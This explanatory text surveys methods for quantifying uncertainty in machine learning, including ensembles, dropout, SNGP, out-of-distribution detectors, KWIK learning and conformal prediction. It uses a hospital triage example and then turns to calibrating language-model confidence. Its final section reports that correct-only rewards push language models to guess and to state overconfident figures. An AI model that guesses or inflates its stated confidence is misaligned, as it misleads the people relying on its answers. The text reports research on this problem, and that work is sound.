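Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, and developers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times and treat each run as a separate model. This requires no extra storage, but 100 runs take 100 times the computation of one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists as weaknesses of the method that the partial networks are closely related, that the results depend on how many units are switched off, and that it underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

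The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and estimates how precisely the data determine its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For a single weight, developers measure the curvature of the total training loss at the trained value. They replace that value with a bell curve centred on it, whose variance is one divided by the curvature. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. A curvature of 1 means the loss is nearly flat and the data barely constrain the weight, so the standard deviation is 1. Developers sample weights from these curves to produce the different models.

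A large network has too many weights for the full calculation, so developers often apply it only to the last layer, which requires no retraining. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which the last-layer version was about as well calibrated as a deep ensemble, with negligible extra computation. But this version treats all the earlier layers as fixed. If those layers convert the 31-year-old woman into the same internal numbers as a young patient with normal oxygen, which researchers call feature collapse, no change to the last layer can separate the two.

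Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent feature collapse. The best known is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Each earlier layer adds a correction to its input, and SNGP limits how quickly that correction can change as the input changes. If two inputs to a layer are 1 unit apart and their corrections differ by at most 0.9, the layer's outputs are at least 0.1 apart.

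SNGP needs only one network and one run per case, but developers have to build in the constraint before training. It also relies on distance from the training data being a good guide to unfamiliarity. The woman's saturation is about ten points below that of the nearest young patient, and she is at least nine years younger than any recorded patient with her saturation. Whether she is far from the training data depends on how the network weighs a year of age against a point of saturation.

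### Separate detectors

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, without changing the model's answer, and the system flags any input whose score passes a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine two common kinds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. One flags inputs for which the highest probability the model assigns to any class is low. The other averages the model's internal numbers for each class in the training data and measures how far a new input's numbers are from the nearest average. Both need little extra computation because the model has already computed most of what they use.

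Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither kind of detector measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A detector based on confidence would flag the ambiguous 70-year-olds but not the 31-year-old woman. A detector based on internal numbers can only use differences that the classifier learned to represent, and a classifier isn't trained to represent differences that don't help with its task.

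In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

More data about the unfamiliar images only partly improved detection. Li, Lu and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A linear classifier given the networks' internal values for both familiar and unfamiliar images still could not cleanly separate the two on the harder sets. Restricting a distance-based detector to the most useful directions in those values raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples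 of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

They conclude that larger models, ensembles and extra training on unusual examples do not solve the underlying problem. This is convincing for detectors that depend on a classifier's internal numbers or outputs. The triage hospitals can search the records directly for any combination of age and saturation, which is simpler. Images have too many pixels for such a search. Developers can instead train a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, but researchers have found that these models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones.

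### How the methods compare under shift

The best-known comparison of these methods is now mainly of historical interest, because it used networks from 2019. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The table shows the expected calibration error across the resulting 80 versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

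| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, but ensembles held up best. Most of their benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

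The ranking was different for a model that predicted clicks on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories in the data. Temperature scaling increased the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. Dropout had the lowest error, at 0.085. The ensemble's error was 0.100, although it still had the best Brier score. In a harder test, they trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on DNA sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. When the best method was at least 90% confident, it was right less than 65% of the time.

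Newer comparisons also favour ensembles in several settings, including versions that need fewer computing resources. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. On shifted census data, this ensemble beat a deep ensemble and dropout on every measure of uncertainty. Strong shift remains a problem for all of these methods. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) used seven engineering datasets and had each method output a range that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. On familiar data, the ranges from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks contained the true value 96% of the time on average. Under the hardest shift, no method that had to answer every case reached its target.

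Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested the uncertainty estimates more directly. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and simulated the answers, so they could calculate how uncertain a model should be. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. A version of SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes scored highest. Adding SNGP's constraint to other networks helped methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, such as Laplace, but not ensembles or dropout.

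Yet the best method for estimating uncertainty was not always the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976 and the ensemble 0.968. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds differed mainly in having unusual combinations of measurements. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, and the ensemble had the highest, at 0.666. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell the wines apart. The 31-year-old woman is also unusual mainly in her combination of values, which suggests that an ensemble would be the better choice for her but would still be unreliable.

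### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

A doctor who wants to respond differently to ambiguous and unfamiliar cases needs a separate estimate of each kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found that none produced separate estimates in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in models that label each part of an image, where the two estimates often rise and fall together.

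Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, found the problem less severe than this suggested. In their simulations, the correct values of the two uncertainties were themselves correlated, at 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers. A good method should reproduce that correlation. The correlation between the ensemble's two estimates was 0.07 too low, and dropout's was 0.08 too high. Dropout's excess rose to 0.24 when the definition also included the model's own systematic error. The models in these experiments predicted numbers from tables of data, so the findings don't overturn the 2024 result for images.

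*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the coupling between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to the entropy formula. Consider four models and two possible answers. If every model is certain, they can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, which gives an epistemic part of 0, 0.81 or 1 bit. A value between 0 and 0.81 requires at least one model to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three models give one of the answers a probability of 0 and the fourth gives it 0.1. The total uncertainty is 0.169 bits, of which 0.117 are aleatoric and 0.051 epistemic. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two answers, no other set of four predictions with this total has a smaller aleatoric part.

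When all the models in an ensemble are very confident, the formula assigns most of any remaining uncertainty to the aleatoric part, even if the input is unfamiliar. This matters more for large networks because they tend to be more confident. In experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric estimate was often better at detecting unfamiliar classes, even though the epistemic estimate is the one meant to detect them. Adding models reduces the problem, because the constraint applies only when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits for an ensemble of N models.

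Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, questions the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Whether data can reduce uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Suppose no young patient with low oxygen ever comes to the three hospitals, and the existing records fit the rules about age and blood oxygen equally well. Another million records from those hospitals would leave the uncertainty about the woman of 31 unchanged. If the rules are free of noise, one record of such a patient from another hospital would remove it. Young proves that the entropy formula counts this uncertainty as epistemic even though no amount of data from the same source reduces it.

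Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can have little relation to the uncertainty that remains given the data. If training pushes every network towards the same prediction, their disagreement disappears but the uncertainty remains. If each network instead fits the same fixed dataset exactly, the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the developers spread the random starting points.

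The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also moves when developers add inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that an additional measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A blood test, for example, might explain why one of the two 70-year-olds recovered at home and the other did not. Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, argues that total uncertainty usually matters most for decisions, since a self-driving car should return control to the driver whichever kind it meets. For the hospitals, the best use of an epistemic estimate is probably to rank cases for a doctor's attention, because its size in bits depends too heavily on the method to mean much.

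### Guarantees and what they cost

Knows-What-It-Knows (KWIK) learning, used earlier to compare two triage rules, offers a guarantee that the methods above lack. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it more generally, requiring that, with high probability, every answer other than "I don't know" be accurate to within a tolerance ε. The guarantee does not depend on which inputs arrive or in what order, so distribution shift alone can't break it.

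The earlier example left out noise, which makes the requirement more demanding. Suppose identical patients sometimes need intensive care and sometimes don't, and the learner has to estimate how often they do. A standard bound says that n outcomes are enough to get within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − δ if

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% certainty, the learner would output "I don't know" for about 740 patients of each type.

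*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a rule under which exactly one combination of n yes-or-no inputs has a positive answer. Even without noise, a learner that is not allowed to be wrong can need 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. A learner that answers "no" until corrected makes only one mistake, but in triage that mistake could be about the one patient who needed intensive care.

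Allowing a learner a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of times it may need to abstain. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), a learner that has a finite list of N rules and may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)) abstentions. For about a million rules, one permitted mistake lowers the limit to about 2,000 abstentions, and two lower it to about 300.

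A more basic difficulty is that a large neural network can fit all the records and still give almost any answer for a patient unlike those in them. A learner that answered only when every network consistent with the data agreed would therefore almost never answer. To get useful answers, developers have to assume that some of these networks are implausible, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption. A five-member ensemble samples only five of the possible networks, so their agreement does not guarantee that the others would agree.

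Some theorists have therefore settled for weaker guarantees. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) recounts that early methods with strict guarantees could not learn even rectangles, such as the rule "age 60 to 70 and saturation 85% to 90%". Later work allowed a small rate of errors on shifted data while limiting how often the learner declines to predict on familiar cases. This approach works for many more kinds of rule, and halving the error bound takes roughly four times as many cases.

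But a guarantee can exist without a practical algorithm to achieve it. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers rules that separate two answers with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is probably no efficient algorithm that either predicts accurately on new data or detects that the data have shifted, even for these simple rules. The problem is even harder when an adversary inserts cases. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that a learner can then handle such rules with two inputs, but leaves open whether it can do so with three or more.

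The problem becomes easier if the learner can choose which cases people label. The *Equivalence* paper gives an algorithm for straight-line rules that chooses cases this way and still provides a strong guarantee about when to abstain. The triage developers could similarly describe a hypothetical 31-year-old patient with a saturation of 84% and ask a doctor what care she would need, before any such patient arrived.

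## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

KWIK learning guarantees the accuracy of every answer but rarely answers. Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, but it works with any model, including a large neural network. It outputs a prediction set, a list of possible answers, and limits how often the list leaves out the true one. Developers choose the maximum error rate, α, in advance. With α = 10%, the sets should contain the true answer for at least 90% of new cases, a share known as the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s.

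### Building the sets

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps for a classifier:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true label. A high score means the true label fitted badly.
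3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, output every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the triage hospitals hold out 99 patients and choose an error rate of 10%. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the model outputs every level of care to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.30.

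| Patient | Home | Ward | Intensive care | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | home, ward |
| B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | home |

Scores from the model's own training cases would make q too small. Full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside, but it adds each new patient to the training data with every possible label in turn and retrains the model each time. Triage would require three training runs per patient.

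The same steps work for numerical predictions, with the size of the error as the score. If the model predicts a stay of 6 days and q is 2.5 days, the prediction set is the interval from 3.5 to 8.5 days. Every patient gets an interval of the same width. Developers can instead divide each error by an estimate of how much stays vary among similar patients, which gives wider intervals to less predictable patients.

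### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that draws without replacement from a fixed list are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

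The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is no higher than q. Imagine adding the new patient's score to the other 99. If the patients are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is no higher than q if it has one of the first 90, so the chance of coverage is 90/100. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

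where the upper limit again assumes no ties.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality. A poor model gets the same coverage with larger sets, and a set that lists every label always contains the true one. With only eight held-out patients and an error rate of 10%, the required position is the ninth, which doesn't exist, so the method has to list every label for every patient.

Coverage therefore means little without the size of the sets. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to electrical recordings of the uterus. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes and 27.3% contained one. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors, about 10% of cases, must have been among the sets with one outcome, and more than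 a third of those sets were wrong. A doctor who took 90% coverage to mean that a single-outcome prediction is right 90% of the time would be badly misled.

### Coverage on average and for each patient

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same q for every new patient. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) emphasises this mismatch. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much the long-run coverage varies between calibration sets. With 99 held-out patients, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a hospital could easily end up with 86% or 94%. With 1,000, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

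The more serious problem is that the guarantee averages over patients, which a larger calibration set does not change. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. These predictions satisfy marginal coverage, which is averaged over all patients. Patients would presumably prefer conditional coverage, which requires the chosen rate to hold for each combination of features.

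With "home" at 97%, the 31-year-old woman's prediction set contains only that wrong answer. The hospitals can still have 90% coverage because patients like her are rare.

Barber and colleagues explain why no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible population and still be informative. If features vary continuously, no earlier patient had exactly the same values as the new one. Without assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, a method cannot rule out any outcome for the new patient. For numerical predictions, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every such point. In triage, the equivalent would be listing all three levels of care for most patients.

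Barber and colleagues also consider a more modest aim of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it (0.5% / 10%). But this requires very wide intervals, and they prove that no method can do substantially better unless it makes assumptions about the population or restricts which subgroups count.

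### Coverage for chosen groups

Developers can choose a limited set of subgroups in advance and calculate a separate q for each. The guarantee then holds within each subgroup, provided the subgroups do not overlap.

This would help the 31-year-old woman if the hospitals had defined a group for patients under 40 with a saturation below 88%. With no held-out patients in that group, the method would have to list all three levels of care, and the doctor would correctly see that the model has no evidence about her. But someone has to think of the group first, and each group needs at least nine held-out patients before a 90% set can exclude any level of care.

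Developers can also calibrate separately for each true label. A new patient's true label is unknown, so the method compares each possible label's score with that label's own q. This matters when the dangerous outcome is rare. If 5% of patients need intensive care, sets that always list "home" and "ward" but never "intensive care" have 95% coverage. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines this problem in lung cancer patients. When most patients do not have the event doctors want to catch, those patients' scores largely determine a shared q, and coverage can fall well below the target for patients who do have the event.

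Groups often overlap, since a patient can be both over 70 and at Hospital 3. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that guarantees coverage in every group on such a list. In its simpler version, coverage in a group can exceed the target by up to

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients)

With ten groups and 1,000 held-out patients, this is about ten percentage points for a group containing a tenth of the patients, so a 90% target guarantees only that coverage will be between 90% and 100%. A randomised version achieves exactly 90%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in practice, partly because the method's guarantee is stronger.

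Separate calibration can also make little difference. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) grouped intensive care patients by which of their measurements were missing and calibrated each group separately. For one model, this changed the prediction sets of only about 1% of patients on average.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Four of them met the target on test patients from the original dataset. The best reached 98.4%, and each of its sets contained a single answer. On patients from a different hospital dataset, the coverage of all five fell to between 21%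 and 25%, and a doctor could not have detected the drop from the sets alone.

If developers know how the population has changed, they can correct for it by weighting the held-out cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a diagnostic model calibrated on equal numbers of infant and adult scans but used on a population that is only 5% infants. When developers calculate q, they should then weight each infant's score by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

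Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method and tested it on measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% on unshifted data. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they made some kinds of measurement more common, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. However, coverage varied more from one trial to the next, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of cases:

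effective n = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

In the example of the scans, 100 held-out cases would be worth only about 55.

Weighting also has two demanding requirements. Developers must know the weights or estimate them well, which *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes is a high-dimensional problem, and the relationship between features and answers must stay the same. When Hospital 3 opens its ordinary emergency department, weighting would work only if age and blood oxygen explained the whole difference between the old patients and the new ones. If the old patients were also sicker in ways the model's features do not record, weighting could not correct the error.

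Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require developers to know anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate after each case, once the right answer is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to enlarge the next set. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

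The long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. If the working rate falls below zero, the method outputs every answer, so it cannot miss and the rate rises. If the working rate exceeds 1, the method outputs nothing, so it must miss and the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays within a narrow range, which is possible only if about one case in ten is a miss over the long run. After T cases, the observed error rate is within 181/T of the target for the settings above, so guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 cases. With a step size of 0.05 it would take 1,900, but the sets would change size much more abruptly.

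Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, recalculating q from the previous 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four for which a fixed error rate clearly failed. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the fixed method lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% throughout.

In triage, though, an average over time gives patients only weak protection. A method could list every level of care for nine patients and none for the tenth, and still meet the target. The method also requires knowing what care each patient turned out to need, which a hospital may never learn about people it sent home. Agents that choose their own actions create further problems for exchangeability, which the section on agents covers.

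### Controlling the cost of errors

Ordinary coverage counts all misses equally, but leaving out "intensive care" is usually worse than leaving out "home". Conformal risk control lets developers choose a different loss and limit its average. For triage, they could set the loss at 1 if the set wrongly omits intensive care, 0.2 if it wrongly omits another level and 0 if it contains the right level.

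Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a setting λ that makes the sets larger as it increases. They choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the held-out cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the new case turning out as badly as possible. With 99 patients, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 0.05, the average loss on the held-out patients has to be no more than about 0.04. If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

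They tested the method on a model that outlines gut polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and they set a limit of 10% on its average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the model missed 9.87% of each polyp on average. The limit again applies only to the average, so the model could miss one polyp completely and still meet it by outlining nine others perfectly.

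The guarantee requires a loss that never increases as the set grows. Some losses can increase, such as the share of marked pixels that are healthy, which can rise as the model marks more of the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that can increase in this way, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the developers chose. One remedy replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the sets much larger than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a less conservative one that adjusts the average loss instead. The guarantee for the less conservative remedy holds only as the number of held-out cases grows without limit.

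### Filtering a language model's claims

A language model can word an answer in too many ways to list all the acceptable ones. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed removing doubtful claims from the answer instead. Their method, as described in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), splits an answer into factual claims, gives each a risk score and keeps only those that score below a threshold. The risk score could come from any of the confidence estimates in the next section.

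Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 answers. To set the threshold, developers find the false claim with the lowest risk score in each answer, since a threshold above that score would keep that claim. They then use the tenth smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. If it is 0.25, the system keeps only claims with a risk below 0.25. By the same argument from ranks, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims, provided the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones.

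*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) treats the claims left after filtering as the prediction set. But here greater caution makes the set smaller, and the method can meet its target by deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains no false ones. It is therefore useful to report how much of the answer is kept alongside coverage.

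Reasoning is harder to filter because claims depend on each other. If the system deletes "her oxygen saturation is 84%" but keeps "so she needs intensive care", the conclusion loses its support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that links each claim to those that follow from it, then filters the resulting graph so that the remaining argument stays coherent. The guarantee assumes that the links are correct, but correct links may be unavailable in practice.

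*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage that closely followed the target at every level tested. Among the methods that met the target, the paper's method came closest to it and was the most efficient, meaning the least overcautious.

### When a set is more useful than a single confidence

A prediction set is most useful when there are several possible answers and the next step depends on which of them remain. A confidence of 62% in "home" doesn't show whether the other 38% is for the ward or for intensive care. The set "home, ward" leaves out intensive care, and a doctor could then keep the patient under observation for a few hours. Sets also suit automated systems that can prepare for every listed possibility, such as a self-driving car that avoids all the places where a pedestrian might step.

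A prediction set adds little when a question has only two possible answers, because it can contain only one answer or both, whereas a calibrated probability distinguishes 55% from 85%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set should ideally be no larger than necessary and should grow with the model's uncertainty, but that the coverage guarantee does not ensure either property.

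A set also leaves out probabilities that might change a decision. Patient A's 5% chance of needing intensive care falls below the threshold, but a doctor might well order another test because of it. The set would also be the same if "home" and "ward" each had a probability of 47.5%. When some errors are much more harmful than others, the doctor should see the calibrated probabilities as well as the set.

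## Getting calibrated confidence from language models

Filtering a language model's claims requires a risk score for each claim, and the model's token probabilities do not provide one directly. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, and picks a token. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, rather than whether the finished answer is likely to be correct.

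Suppose the triage hospitals replace their classifier with a language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a recommendation. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For one patient, the possible replies might be:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Admit him to the ward | 0.28 |
| He needs intensive care | 0.25 |
| Send him to intensive care | 0.25 |
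| Intensive care | 0.20 |
| Send him home | 0.02 |

The most probable reply is the ward, at 28%. Yet the model gives intensive care 70% in total, spread over three wordings.

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer replies lower scores. If every token has a probability of 95%, a reply of 20 tokens has a probability of 36% and a reply of 40 tokens has 13%. Developers can average the token probabilities instead, but then a doubtful token barely lowers the score when the others are easy to predict. If 19 tokens in a sentence have a probability of 99% and the token for the patient's oxygen reading has 30%, the average is still 96%.

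Models that reason in writing before they answer add another difficulty, because once a model has written "so he needs intensive care", it is almost certain to repeat those words in its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The average token probability of the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one 72% of the time. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36, because the probabilities were far too high.

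Questions with a fixed list of options avoid most of these problems. Developers can label the options A, B and C and read the probability the model gives each letter. However, *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that these probabilities can depend on the wording and order of the options, and that the most probable letter can differ from the answer the model would write out.

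### Stated confidence, repeated samples and internal probes

The easiest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence in its reply, as in "intensive care, 90%". This is called verbalized confidence. It takes only one reply and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. But the model generates the number like any other text, so the number reflects accuracy only if training makes it do so. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) how likely they were to answer factual questions correctly. The correlation between the stated figures and their actual accuracy was 0.04.

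Stated confidence also tends to cluster at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on maths problems. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they also gave high confidence to their wrong answers.

Agreement among sampled replies gives a confidence estimate that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. The hospitals could submit the same notes ten times, with the model choosing each token at random according to its probability. If seven replies recommend intensive care, the confidence in that recommendation is 70%. This method takes ten times as much computation, and a person or a program has to judge which replies mean the same thing.

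Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues automated that step in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Put answers that imply each other in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the probabilities are hidden, use each group's share of the samples.
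4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The five replies in the table form three groups, with probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. Their semantic entropy is 0.99 bits, compared with 2.09 bits if each wording counted separately. If the model always recommended intensive care, in ten equally likely wordings, the ordinary entropy would be 3.32 bits and the semantic entropy would be zero. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and check whether new answers to those questions agree with the claim.

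Semantic entropy is a ranking score, so developers still need labelled cases to convert it into the probability that an answer is correct, for instance with Platt scaling. It also detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a language model had learned from the three hospitals' records that young patients go home, it might recommend "home" for the 31-year-old woman in all ten samples, which would give a semantic entropy of zero.

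A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a question and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Probes take little compute to run but need labelled questions and access to the model's internals. They can also be poorly calibrated on questions unlike those they were trained on. In tests by Damani and colleagues, a probe of this kind had an ECE of 0.10 on questions similar to its training data and 0.38 on other datasets.

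Several of these ideas go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models judge their own answers, and used the probability a model gave to the word "true" as its confidence. Finally, they trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

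### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Developers now train language models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know. The reward is also the same whether the model states a confidence of 20% or 99%, so it does nothing to make stated confidence accurate.

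Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and again in *Nature* in 2026, that benchmarks create the same incentive when they count only correct answers. They propose a penalty for wrong ones. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set out the rule. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

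p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering at 80% confidence is worth 0.2 on average, and answering at 70% is worth −0.2.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A threshold gives a model a reason to decline doubtful questions, but a doctor may want the confidence itself. Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a confidence q, and subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward. With o equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

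reward = o − (q − o)²

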